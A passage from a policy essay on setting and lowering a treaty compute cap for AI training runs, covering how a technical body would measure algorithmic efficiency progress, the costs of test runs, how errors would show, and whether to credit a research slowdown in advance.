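Suppose that after a year the smallest successful run takes 4×10^23 FLOP, which makes the measured rate of progress 2.5× a year. The body should set the cap lower than 4×10^23 FLOP to allow for six months of expected progress, since the cap has to hold until the next test. At the measured rate, that means dividing by 1.6, which gives a cap of 2.5×10^23 FLOP.

The training runs themselves are affordable. MIRI estimates that each would cost around a million dollars, so twenty attempts a year would cost about $20 million at first and less as the cap fell. Measuring how long it takes to match GPT-2's loss would be much cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this as a simple measure of efficiency, but say a fuller one would include practical capabilities and dependence on scale. Most of the tests should therefore be close to the cap in size, where a new method would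 do the most damage.

Finding the true minimum is harder. If the testers are less skilled than the best developers, m(t) will be too high, and so will the cap. The body could pay outside experts for improvements. Interviews with contributors to the contest that produced Muon, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, suggest that human labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in training speed. At that price, doubling the speed would take 70 successive gains and cost about $175,000, although later gains would presumably cost more. AI agents found improvements more cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, so they could assist the experts but not replace them.

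Legal training runs would provide more evidence. Under MIRI's draft, anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must submit the code, the training data and a compute estimate, and the technical body can ask for copies of the model. Scher and colleagues expect this to help the body follow algorithmic progress and adjust the thresholds. But because those runs may use only approved methods, they wouldn't reveal better methods that people had found illegally. The technical body would need to test unapproved methods itself, in secure facilities and without publishing the results.

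### How errors would show

The cap is falling at the right speed if the best new models that developers train from scratch under it stay about equally capable, too slowly if those models keep getting better, and too fast if they get worse. Each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds 6.5 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so if the best new models improve by two points in a year, the cap has become about 36% too high.

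This check has limits. Developers can train for known tests, and they may not bother to train at the cap if they can sell older, larger models. It also can't detect secret methods.

One unusual year shouldn't determine the rate for the next five. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI assistance could cause a temporary spurt by improving only one part of training. Suppose two necessary steps take equal amounts of compute, and AI cuts the compute for one of them tenfold. Total compute falls 1.8-fold, but no further improvement to that step can bring the total gain above 2×. Measured progress could also stay at 3× for a year or more after new discoveries slow, as developers put unused methods from before the treaty into their models.

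### When to credit a slowdown

Negotiators can assume a slowdown in advance and lower the cap only as fast as the model predicts efficiency will improve, or they can wait until measurements confirm the slowdown. The table compares these approaches for a freeze that starts when efficiency is improving 3× a year. Under the second, more cautious approach, the technical body measures efficiency once a year and assumes it will improve as much in the next year as it did in the last. For the first year, it assumes 3×.

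| End of year | Credited in advance | Credited after measurement, if research slows as predicted | Credited after measurement, if it doesn't slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0×10^23 | 3.3×10^23 | 3.3×10^23 |
| 2 | 2.1×10^23 | 1.6×10^23 | 1.1×10^23 |
| 3 | 1.2×10^23 | 1.1×10^23 | 3.7×10^22 |
| 4 | 7.9×10^22 | 7.2×10^22 | 1.2×10^22 |
| 5 | 5.5×10^22 | 5.1×10^22 | 4.1×10^21 |

If the freeze slows research as predicted, waiting to credit the slowdown does very little harm, since the cap is 22% lower than necessary in the second year and 6% lower in the fifth. If the freeze doesn't slow research and nobody corrects the schedule, crediting a slowdown in advance leaves the cap 13 times too high after five years. Barnett's catalogue of innovations is a reason to take seriously the possibility that the freeze won't slow research.

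Governments can also correct a cap that is too low more easily than one that is too high. They can raise a low cap the following year, although they will have lost a year of research and products. If the cap is too high, someone may legally train a dangerous model, and lowering the cap afterwards won't remove the model. Barnett points out that governments would then have to monitor how people use chips to run models as well as to train them, which is much harder.

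Waiting for evidence works only if the cap falls by default. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. Either country could therefore keep the cap at 10^24 FLOP indefinitely by withholding approval. Negotiators could avoid this by writing into the treaty that the cap falls by at least a factor of 3 each year unless both countries agree to a slower decline. A government that believed research had slowed would then have to produce the measurements to prove it.
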